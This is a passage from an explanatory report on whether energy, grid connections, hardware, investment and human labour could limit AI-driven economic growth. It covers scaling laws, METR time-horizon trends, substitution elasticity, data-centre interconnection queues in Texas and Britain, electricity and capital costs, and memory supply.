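# Energy, hardware, investment and human labour as limits on AI-driven economic growth

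## How forecasts get from computing power to economic growth

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make the world economy grow by about 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent rate. Many economists expect a much smaller or much later effect. Much of the dispute is about what could limit growth. AI needs electricity, buildings and chips, which take years to supply, and investors who will pay for them before the returns arrive. The economy also depends on plenty of work that machines do not yet do, which may hold output back however good machines become at everything else.

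Forecasts of rapid growth rest on a chain of cause and effect. Companies spend money on chips, data centres to house them and power to run them. This gives them computing power, or compute, which they use to train and run AI models. More compute and better methods of using it produce more capable models. These models take over tasks that people now do for pay, which raises output. Some of the extra output goes into more chips and power, and the cycle repeats with more compute.

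It is plausible that more computing power makes AI more capable, that more capable AI automates more tasks, and that this automation raises output. The size of each effect is harder to estimate. Because the effects multiply, a forecaster who somewhat overestimates each one will greatly overestimate growth.

### The growth rates at stake

In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, which doubles it every 35 years. That rate held steady through electrification, the chemical revolution and the arrival of the computer. The economist Matt Clancy emphasises this steadiness in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, though they disagree about almost all of its implications. World output grows by about 3% a year and so doubles about every 23 years. If it grew by 30% a year, it would double in about two years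 and eight months and be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which real world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recovery from a disaster that, for example, halves output. They consider widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century about as likely as not. The debate between Besiroglu and Clancy uses a slightly different threshold, growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Assuming that AI able to do most human tasks arrives, Besiroglu puts the probability of such growth at 65%, while Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%.

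### From money to compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time of the study. The hardware to train one of them would cost around 200 billion dollars.

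Epoch AI extends a trend unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The disruptions it takes most seriously are a change in investor sentiment or regulation and a shortage of chips or energy, which could slow trends, and the automation of AI research, which could speed them up. It also expects continued growth in AI companies' revenue, the last step from computing power to economic growth. That revenue had been tripling every year, and at that pace would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

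According to the study, the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. Both rates can continue for a while because a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity and can take a growing share. But if they persisted, one run would need all the installed capacity within five to seven years. Before then, either capacity must grow faster or training compute must grow more slowly.

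### From compute to capability

Forecasters can say something about what the extra compute buys because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources that went into it. In its simplest form a scaling law looks like this:

L = E + k · C^(−a)

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of a text, and C is training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers find k and a by fitting the curve to training runs of different sizes.

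For illustration, suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.15, and a current model has an error of 2.0, which is 0.3 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, and the error falls to 1.91. A thousand times the compute brings it down to 1.81. The error falls predictably, but each equal reduction takes more compute than the last. Halving the excess takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase.

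The formula predicts only a model's error, not whether the model can repair a faulty program or whether a firm would pay for the repair. A fall in error from 1.91 to 1.81 might bring a valuable new skill or hardly any visible change. To predict skill from error, forecasters need a second regularity, such as Epoch AI's observation that once models begin to improve at a task with scale, they tend to keep improving predictably. Tasks on which models have shown no progress have no trend to extend, so Epoch AI treats its projections as a minimum and declines to predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task.

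Better methods act on the same formula. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can reach the same error with half the compute, so forecasters often multiply the two quantities and call the product effective compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grew threefold (an assumed figure), effective compute would grow 13.5-fold. Researchers have to infer efficiency from results because they can't count it as they count chips. Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need growing compute to discover better methods. If so, a shortage of chips would slow growth in both compute and efficiency.

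The newest evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied internal data there from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speedup, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in the research.

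This result would be important if outsiders could check it, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings need not contradict each other, because spending buys researchers and data as well as chips. But they leave open how much of the speed-up would continue if spending stopped growing.

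### How fast capability is rising

Growth forecasters use METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

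Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The choice of starting year greatly affects a forecast, because the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, but 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

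METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few to establish an upper bound on its ability. METR came to regard any estimate over 16 hours as unreliable.

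METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

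*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post from late 2026 by a pseudonymous analyst, re-analysed the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, but it could also change if METR happened to use more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and the public data can't be used to test this.

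Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models covered most of that easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, going from about 4 minutes (GPT-4) to about 40 (o1) on Lee's list. Some of the rapid growth in those years was therefore easier to achieve than it appears, but this does not apply to progress since then.

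A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results on many AI tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the two rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models in METR's sample.

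Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds a reason for caution about the recent speed-up, because the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Most jobs do not produce answers that can be checked this way. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways in which METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, all of which METR acknowledges: models do not have to deal with other agents, rarely have to economise on a scarce resource, and seldom face serious consequences for mistakes.

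Naam estimates the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. A different adjustment would change the estimate, but hardly enough to close a gap of that size.

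OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Benchmark horizons still suggest that firms can delegate far more than they actually can today. Whether this shortfall matters for long-run growth depends on whether real-world success keeps rising, and the data so far cover only seven months.

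### From automated tasks to output

If AI models become good at a large share of work, how much they add to output will depend on how well the work they do can substitute for the rest.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs towards one of them when its relative price falls by 1%. For a removal firm's vans and drivers, σ is close to zero, because a firm with ten of each gains nothing from an eleventh van. It is high for gas and electric heating, since a firm can switch its office to electricity when gas becomes expensive.

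The standard formula for output from two inputs is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, X is the input that machines can supply in bulk, Z is the scarce one (human work, say) and a is the weight of X in production. When σ is exactly 1 the formula turns into Y = X^a · Z^(1−a). Let both inputs start at 1 and carry equal weight, then increase X and leave Z alone:

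| Elasticity σ | Output when X is 10 | Output when X is 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, abundance of one input cannot make up for scarcity of the other, and the scarce input limits output. In the first row, a hundredfold increase in machine work less than doubles output. If each input earns what it adds at the margin, machine work's share of costs in that row falls from 50% to 9% when X reaches 10. Besiroglu mentions agriculture as a precedent, since farming shrank to a small part of the economy once machines could plough and harvest.

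The limit of 2 holds only while workers keep their current tasks and machines take on no new ones. Clancy describes an assembly line on which machines take over half the stations. The line runs no faster if the displaced workers cannot do anything else, but if they can retrain and join the remaining stations, those stations run twice as fast, and so does the line. The weights can also change. With σ at 0.5, the upper limit is 1/(1 − a), so if a is the share of tasks that machines perform, the limit is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. When machines perform every task, the formula no longer contains a scarce human task, and growth models behave quite differently.

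### Lower, slower or later

People who say that electricity or human labour will "limit" AI-driven growth can mean very different things.

A limit can lower the final level of output. If poor substitution means that AI doubles world output over ten years and then adds nothing more, growth runs about 7 percentage points higher for a decade, which is remarkable but far from explosive, and then returns to normal.

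A limit can also reduce the growth rate. An economy that grows by 10% a year instead of 30% is 2.6 times its original size after ten years, rather than almost 14 times, and the gap widens every year.

A limit can also delay faster growth. If growth of 30% begins three years late, and output grows by 3% a year in the meantime, output at every later date is about half of what it would have been without the delay. The economy still reaches the same level of output, but about three years later.

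These cases look much the same in the data for the first few years of a shortfall, which is one reason the argument is hard to settle. Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of a delay with a growth model in which investment takes effect gradually, and predicted growth fell only slightly. Besiroglu makes the bolder claim that poor substitution also mostly postpones explosive growth. He argues that advances have limited effect while some tasks remain unautomated, and that output jumps once the last of those tasks are automated. Clancy replies that firms have had strong reasons to automate their bottlenecks for a century and have spent more and more on doing so, yet growth has stayed at 2%. On his reading, the gradual pace of automation sets the growth rate, and a long enough series of delays amounts to slow growth. The main disagreement is over whether AI will automate the remaining tasks much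 faster than earlier machines would have.

A limit that delays growth can also start to lower its rate. A two-year wait for a grid connection is only a delay, but it lowers the growth rate if it lengthens every year because construction can't keep up with demand. And because each step from computing power to economic growth depends on the one before, easing one limit helps only until the next one binds.

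| Link in the chain | What can hold it back | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money into chips and power | Cost of capital, a loss of confidence after overbuilding | Delay after a bust; a lower rate if spending can grow only as fast as the economy |
| Chips and power into compute | Grid connections, construction, chip and memory factories | Delay from long lead times; a lower rate if supply keeps lagging |
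| Compute into capability | Diminishing returns to scale, human judgement and slow experiments in AI research | Lower rate |
| Capability into automated tasks | Unreliable models, physical work, slow adoption by firms | Delay, or a lower level where tasks stay human |
| Automated tasks into output | Low elasticity of substitution, weak links | Lower level for as long as the weak links last |
| Output back into compute | Revenue that arrives late or goes to other uses | Lower rate |

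## Electric power and the construction of data centres

The largest AI data centres can use as much electricity as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computers at the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

Developers can pay for a site like this, but they have to wait for much of what it needs. If the wait stays constant, it only delays AI computing power, but if it lengthens as developers ask for more, it also slows the growth of that computing power.

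### From empty land to a working site

A data centre needs power for cooling and electrical losses as well as for its computers. Epoch AI assumes that a whole site needs about 1.2 times as much power as its computers if a company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. A developer who wants to run 1 GW of computers would therefore ask the local utility for 1.2 to 1.4 GW.

Engineers then carry out an interconnection study. They model the network with the new load, including at peak demand and after the loss of a line or power station, and work out which new lines and substations it will need. The results go out of date when the plans for another project nearby change. GovTech reports that in Texas, where engineers studied large sites one at a time, repeated studies delayed projects and invalidated earlier results. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which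 runs the grid in most of the state, therefore decided to study large sites in groups.

At the start of August 2026, ERCOT planned to begin studying the first group by 2 September and publish results in April 2027, and developers would have firm allocations by June, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The allocations would set how much power each site gets in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT expected to finish planning the new transmission lines in autumn 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). A site in the first group would therefore wait about a year and a half for any power, and perhaps until 2032 for all of it.

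Waits in Britain can be longer. Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026) mentions projects waiting up to eight years. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex. The local network operator had reportedly warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

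Meanwhile, the developer orders transformers, which lower the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the site can use, and switchgear, which cuts off faulty circuits. Manufacturers build the largest units to order, so a late order can delay the opening of a finished building. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, checks whether a sample of applicants have purchase orders for such equipment, because a developer who has paid for a transformer probably means to use it.

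Data centres need new generating capacity as well as grid connections. Texas added about 23 GW of capacity in 2025, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By the end of that year, companies had asked to connect another 432 GW, but 77% of it was solar farms and batteries, according to Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. Solar panels produce far less than their rated capacity on average, and batteries only store electricity that other plants produce. Nuclear power is even slower to add. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* describes 12 small reactors from which Amazon hopes to buy 960 MW, but they still need approval and may not run until the mid-2030s.

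Construction itself is fast, with the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Builders open them in stages. Oracle is building a campus of eight buildings for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas. Six were ready by 10 September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

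The last step is commissioning, in which engineers test the power and cooling under load before the computers go into service. In Texas, ERCOT must also approve the site before it draws power. By March 2026 ERCOT had approved about 9.0 GW of large sites but had observed only 3.9 GW in use, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (2026), a tracker that compiles ERCOT's slides. Some of that gap is probably because sites install their computers gradually.

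The grid connection is therefore the slowest step wherever a site depends on new lines. Epoch AI's figure of two years comes from completed sites, so it shows how fast developers can build once they have secured power. Those developers must also have received their transformers and switchgear within two years, or ordered them before breaking ground.

### Why connection queues overstate demand

Requests for grid connections produce by far the largest numbers in this debate, but they are poor forecasts. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, reports that contracts to connect new users of electricity in Britain rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Peak demand in Great Britain was 45 GW. About 315 data centre projects accounted for 73 GW of the total, and 206 projects of 100 MW or more accounted for 93% of that. Ofgem calculates that building all of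 them would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of Britain's annual output.

Ofgem attributes the excess to developers' incentives. A place in the queue costs little, and a plot of land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth much more than one without. A connection offer does not oblige its holder to build, and many developers never intend to. They secure land, permission and a connection, then sell the package to a company that will build. Because any one site may fail, they apply for several, and selling one may make the whole portfolio profitable. Their applications make grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of a place in the queue and attracts more applications. At least 9 GW of British projects entered the queue as batteries and later changed their applications to data centres.

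It is harder to tell how many of the data centres in the queue will be built. When the grid operator asked developers about their plans, they reported final investment decisions for 71 data centres totalling about 20 GW, according to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026). At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per MW, these would cost about £190 billion. The British government thinks the country needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030. Some of the reported decisions are probably not final.

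Speculative applications also delay genuine projects, because network planners have to reserve capacity for projects that nobody will build. An earlier reform of the British queue brought about 7.8 GW of projects forward by an average of six years, according to Capacity's *UK energy regulator promises power crackdown for data centres*. This suggests that much of the wait came from the rules rather than from a shortage of copper or steel. Ofgem now proposes that developers put up £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, which they would lose if they abandoned the project. For a 1 GW site, that is about £238 million to £713 million, enough to deter a landowner who only wants to sell the site.

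The Texas queue is larger. ERCOT (2026) counted 474 GW of requests from large users in June 2026, up from 38 GW in September 2022. About 90% of the 2026 total was for data centres. Peak demand on its grid has never exceeded 91 GW. Some developers apply in several places for one data centre, and Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load would never come. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests, prove that they control a site and make a financial commitment. For the first group study, ERCOT asked for security of $50,000 per MW.

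National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted the applications in September 2026, it conditionally put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 projects (127.9 GW) in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW) from the first study. Exclusion does not prove that a project is speculative, since the developer can try again in the next round. Developers have exaggerated demand severalfold, but what remains would still strain the grid. The top tier alone equals 73% of the record demand on the Texas grid. At the 2025 rate, Texas would need almost three years to add that much nameplate generating capacity, and longer to add that much dependable supply.

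### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the Texas queue. ERCOT paused its group study the same day. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more the approval they need to draw power, so a developer could have to leave a finished building idle. On 21 September Abbott also ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

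The agency resumed work on permits by 16 November. The pause on grid connections appears to have continued, because National Law Review had found no ERCOT notice lifting it as of 28 November. By early December, 95% of the projects had answered the auditors, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December. Abbott had meanwhile lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium of her own.

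Until August, many developers regarded Texas as one of the easiest places in America to build data centres. Four months later, nobody could say when a large site there would be connected to the grid, even though no power station had failed and transformer supplies had not run out. Forecasts that extend construction trends have no good way to account for such a sudden change.

### Why delay costs more than electricity

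A 1 GW data centre that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity (1 GW times 8,760 hours). At $60 per megawatt-hour, a plausible price for a large American user, the electricity costs about $0.53 billion a year.

The hardware costs far more. Epoch AI projected that a leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, or about $22 billion per GW. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of estimated investment, or about $57 billion per GW. The table spreads each sum over five years, assuming that the chips, which make up much of the cost, lose most of their value in that time. It leaves out interest.

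| For 1 GW | At $22 billion per GW | At $57 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per year | $4.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Electricity per year at $60 per MWh | $0.53 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Rise in total yearly cost if electricity doubles in price | 11% | 4% |
| Capital cost of one idle month | $0.37 billion | $0.95 billion |

A developer who has bought chips but cannot switch them on loses as much in one month as electricity would cost for eight months on the lower estimate, or almost 22 months on the higher one. Paying double for electricity for a year is therefore worthwhile if it brings the site into use two months sooner. That is why companies buy inefficient generators and reopen old nuclear plants instead of waiting for cheaper power.

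The calculation overstates the cost for a developer who has not yet bought any chips, because holding land and an empty building costs little compared with holding chips. Most of the projects that Texas held up were probably at that stage. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to $0.3 billion per GW, less than the cost of one idle month in either column. These developers also lose the revenue they would have earned, but nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

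Electricity prices still matter to everyone else on the grid. The market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in charges from a capacity auction to data centres, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. In such an auction, the grid operator pays power stations to be available in future years and passes the cost on to customers. Data centres can afford higher prices much more easily than households can. But households vote, so a price rise that developers hardly notice can lead to a moratorium on new data centres.

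### Can the largest sites keep growing?

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, projected what the leading AI system would need in 2030 if the trends since 2019 continued. The number of chips in leading systems had grown 1.6-fold a year, so the 2030 system would have about 2 million. It would also cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, but they were less sure about the power, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and far more than any existing industrial site used.

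The power needs of leading systems had doubled every year. If they keep doubling and reach 9 GW in June 2030, they will pass 0.75 GW in November 2026, so New Carlisle, at just over 1 GW, is ahead of that path. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the same path reaches 2.25 GW. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. A data centre also does not have to devote all its computers to one system. Still, the largest sites are growing about as fast as Pilz and colleagues projected.

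The projection becomes much more demanding after 2028, when the largest site would have to grow fourfold in two years. No site on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres comes close to 9 GW. This is weak evidence that nobody will build one, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. A developer who builds in under two years could start in the middle of 2028. But the developer would need to have secured the power by then, and a British applicant, or a Texan one in a later study group, could easily wait longer.

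Power supply has not yet slowed the growth of the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, so performance per watt rose by about 25% a year. If the power available to the largest system stopped growing and chips kept improving at that rate, its performance would take about ten years to increase tenfold, compared with two and a half years on the earlier trend.

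### Ways around the grid

The best argument that electricity will not stop AI is that developers can afford almost any alternative to waiting for a grid connection. They can generate their own power, use less when the grid is under strain, or divide the work among data centres in several places.

On-site gas is the most common choice. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbine generators for new sites, according to TechRadar. Chevron is building a plant for a Microsoft data centre in Texas that will have no grid connection. Kern concludes that the Texas projects that go ahead tend to have their own power and a customer. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that such sites may also avoid the state's pause on grid connections.

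Gas prices are unlikely to stop these developers. Each $1 rise in the price per million British thermal units adds about $70 million a year to the fuel bill for 1 GW, assuming a plant that burns 8 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour, a typical mid-range rate. Even a $5 rise would add about $350 million, or about 8% of the lower estimate of the yearly capital cost. TechRadar reports that the conflict in the Middle East has pushed gas prices up sharply, but paying more for gas still costs developers much less than leaving a data centre idle for a year.

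Turbines, pipelines and permits are more serious obstacles. About 35% of the gas projects that applied to a Texas state fund for new power plants withdrew, and developers cited a turbine shortage as one reason, according to Energy Central. A data centre developer can outbid an ordinary power company for a turbine, but until manufacturers expand their factories, this delays another project. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a project called Jupiter. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself against the costs of delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Jupiter is probably the site that Epoch AI lists as OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, which at 1.75 GW would be the third-largest data centre in the world.

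On-site generation also needs an air permit, which in Texas the state's environmental agency issues. From 21 September to mid-November, developers who had turned to gas to avoid the pause on grid connections also faced a pause on air permits.

Solar panels with batteries need no turbine or pipeline. If panels average 20% of their rated output, supplying a constant 1 GW takes 5 GW of panels, plus about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover roughly 16 hours without useful sun. A run of cloudy days requires more, or some gas generators as a reserve. The land for this is easier to find in West Texas than in Essex, which is one reason to doubt that electricity will limit every country equally.

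Using less power when the grid is strained is cheaper. Utilities build grids for a few hours of very high demand each year, and much of the equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to shut down in those hours can often connect without new power stations. Stopping for 50 hours a year would lose it 0.6% of its computing time, worth $25 million to $65 million of capital cost on the figures above. Waiting a month for a firm connection costs about 15 times as much. Developers therefore have good reason to accept interruptions, and grid operators have begun to ask for them. Senate Bill 6 provides for cutting off new large users in Texas during emergencies, and MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, is developing a connection service that does not guarantee power at all times. Accepting interruptions helps less at sites where the local line is too small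 at any hour.

A company can also spread one training run over several sites, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. Each site trains on its own share of the data and exchanges model updates with the others over long-distance cables. Nine grid connections of 1 GW are easier to find than one of 9 GW, though exchanging updates takes time and makes training harder to organise. The nine sites together still need 9 GW, so spreading the run solves the problem of a small local grid but not a national shortage of turbines or electricity.

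Finally, companies could build abroad. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, who founded a media company covering Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there took it for granted that energy would be available. This is one visitor's impression, but people in Virginia and London can't make the same assumption. For now, the American grid matters most to the world's total computing power, because the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, and China only 15%.

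### Local opposition

Most of these alternatives require the consent of nearby residents, and on-site gas makes that consent harder to get. TechRadar describes turbines at some sites as about as loud as an international airport. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that opposition over water, pollution and grid reliability grew in communities across Texas throughout 2026, among Republicans as well as Democrats. In July, New York stopped issuing certain permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

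Data centre jobs do little to win local support. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%. Sales tax revenue was 34% higher than the previous year, so the city government and some residents gain. But tenants who pay the higher rents and don't work at the site have little reason to want another data centre.

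Developers can easily afford to offer more. An extra $100 million a year for the neighbours of a 1 GW site would add about 2% to its yearly cost on the lower estimate, so it is surprising that developers have not settled more of these disputes with money. Perhaps they will, now that a governor has lost office in a state where data centres were a campaign issue. However, payments may not satisfy people who object mainly to AI itself.

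### Electricians and other trades

Worker shortages are among the problems delaying several billion-dollar projects, according to a Utility Dive report cited by The Week. Building data centres takes many electricians, and connecting them to the grid takes line workers and substation crews. Because a finished site needs few staff, demand for these trades depends on how much capacity developers add each year, not on how much already exists.

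Exponential growth worsens the shortage of skilled workers because training them takes years. If total capacity doubles every year, annual construction also doubles, and so does the number of workers needed unless each one gets more done. An American electrician typically trains for four or five years. Annual construction would grow 16-fold over four years of doubling, but a trade school that doubled its intake at the start would produce no extra qualified electricians until the end of that period at the earliest.

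Developers can get around a shortage of electricians for a while. They can offer higher pay to draw electricians away from offices and housing, bring in crews from other states, and order factory-built electrical rooms that workers only need to connect on site. They can afford the higher wages because an idle month costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A shortage of line workers is harder to get around, because many of them have to keep the existing grid running. A shortage of skilled tradespeople is therefore more likely than a high electricity price to lower the growth rate for years, and it would affect sites with their own gas turbines as well as those on the grid.

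### Forecasts of a halt by 2030

Several firms, including the insurance broker Howden, have warned that a lack of power could stop the AI boom by 2030. Howden's data, which come from the US Energy Information Administration and S&P Global, show that since 2000 data centre demand has grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. TechRadar's account of Howden's report says that American data centres' demand for power exceeds supply by ten times. That can't be right, because data centres can't consume more electricity than they receive, and the figure appears to compare the two growth rates instead.

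Those rates fit the rest of the data, since they would raise the data centres' share of the grid from 0.1% in 2000 to almost 5% in 2025, and Howden reports 5%. If both rates continued, the share would reach about 11% in 2030, and from 2031 data centres would grow by more each year, in absolute terms, than the entire grid. This gives the date some support, but the calculation assumes that the grid will keep growing by 2% regardless of demand. Total American electricity use barely rose for much of the period from 2000 to 2025, which gave utilities little reason to build faster. Howden itself considers the alternative that data centres get up to 58% of their power from other sources.

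In June 2026, the consultancy Gartner made the more modest claim that access to power might replace chips as the main limit on data centre growth by 2030, according to *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026). That claim is compatible with slower but continued growth, although the article's title refers to a halt.

Goldman Sachs estimates that only 50% of planned data centre capacity may be completed in the near term, according to The Week. If planned capacity doubles every year, developers who complete half of it reach each planned level only one year late. The slowdown would last longer only if the completed share kept falling, for example to a quarter the next year and an eighth the year after.

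## Chips, memory and the factories that make them

Data centres need chips as well as a grid connection. The most important chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, which are designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. An accelerator combines a processor with very fast memory, and only a few companies can make either.

By late 2026 memory was probably scarcer than electricity. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, expects the power capacity secured by cloud companies to more than double in 2027, while the market for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, grows by only about 25%. SK hynix benefits when customers worry about shortages, and AI companies can take memory that would have gone into phones, but the gap between the two growth rates is wide.

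### From lithography machine to server

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

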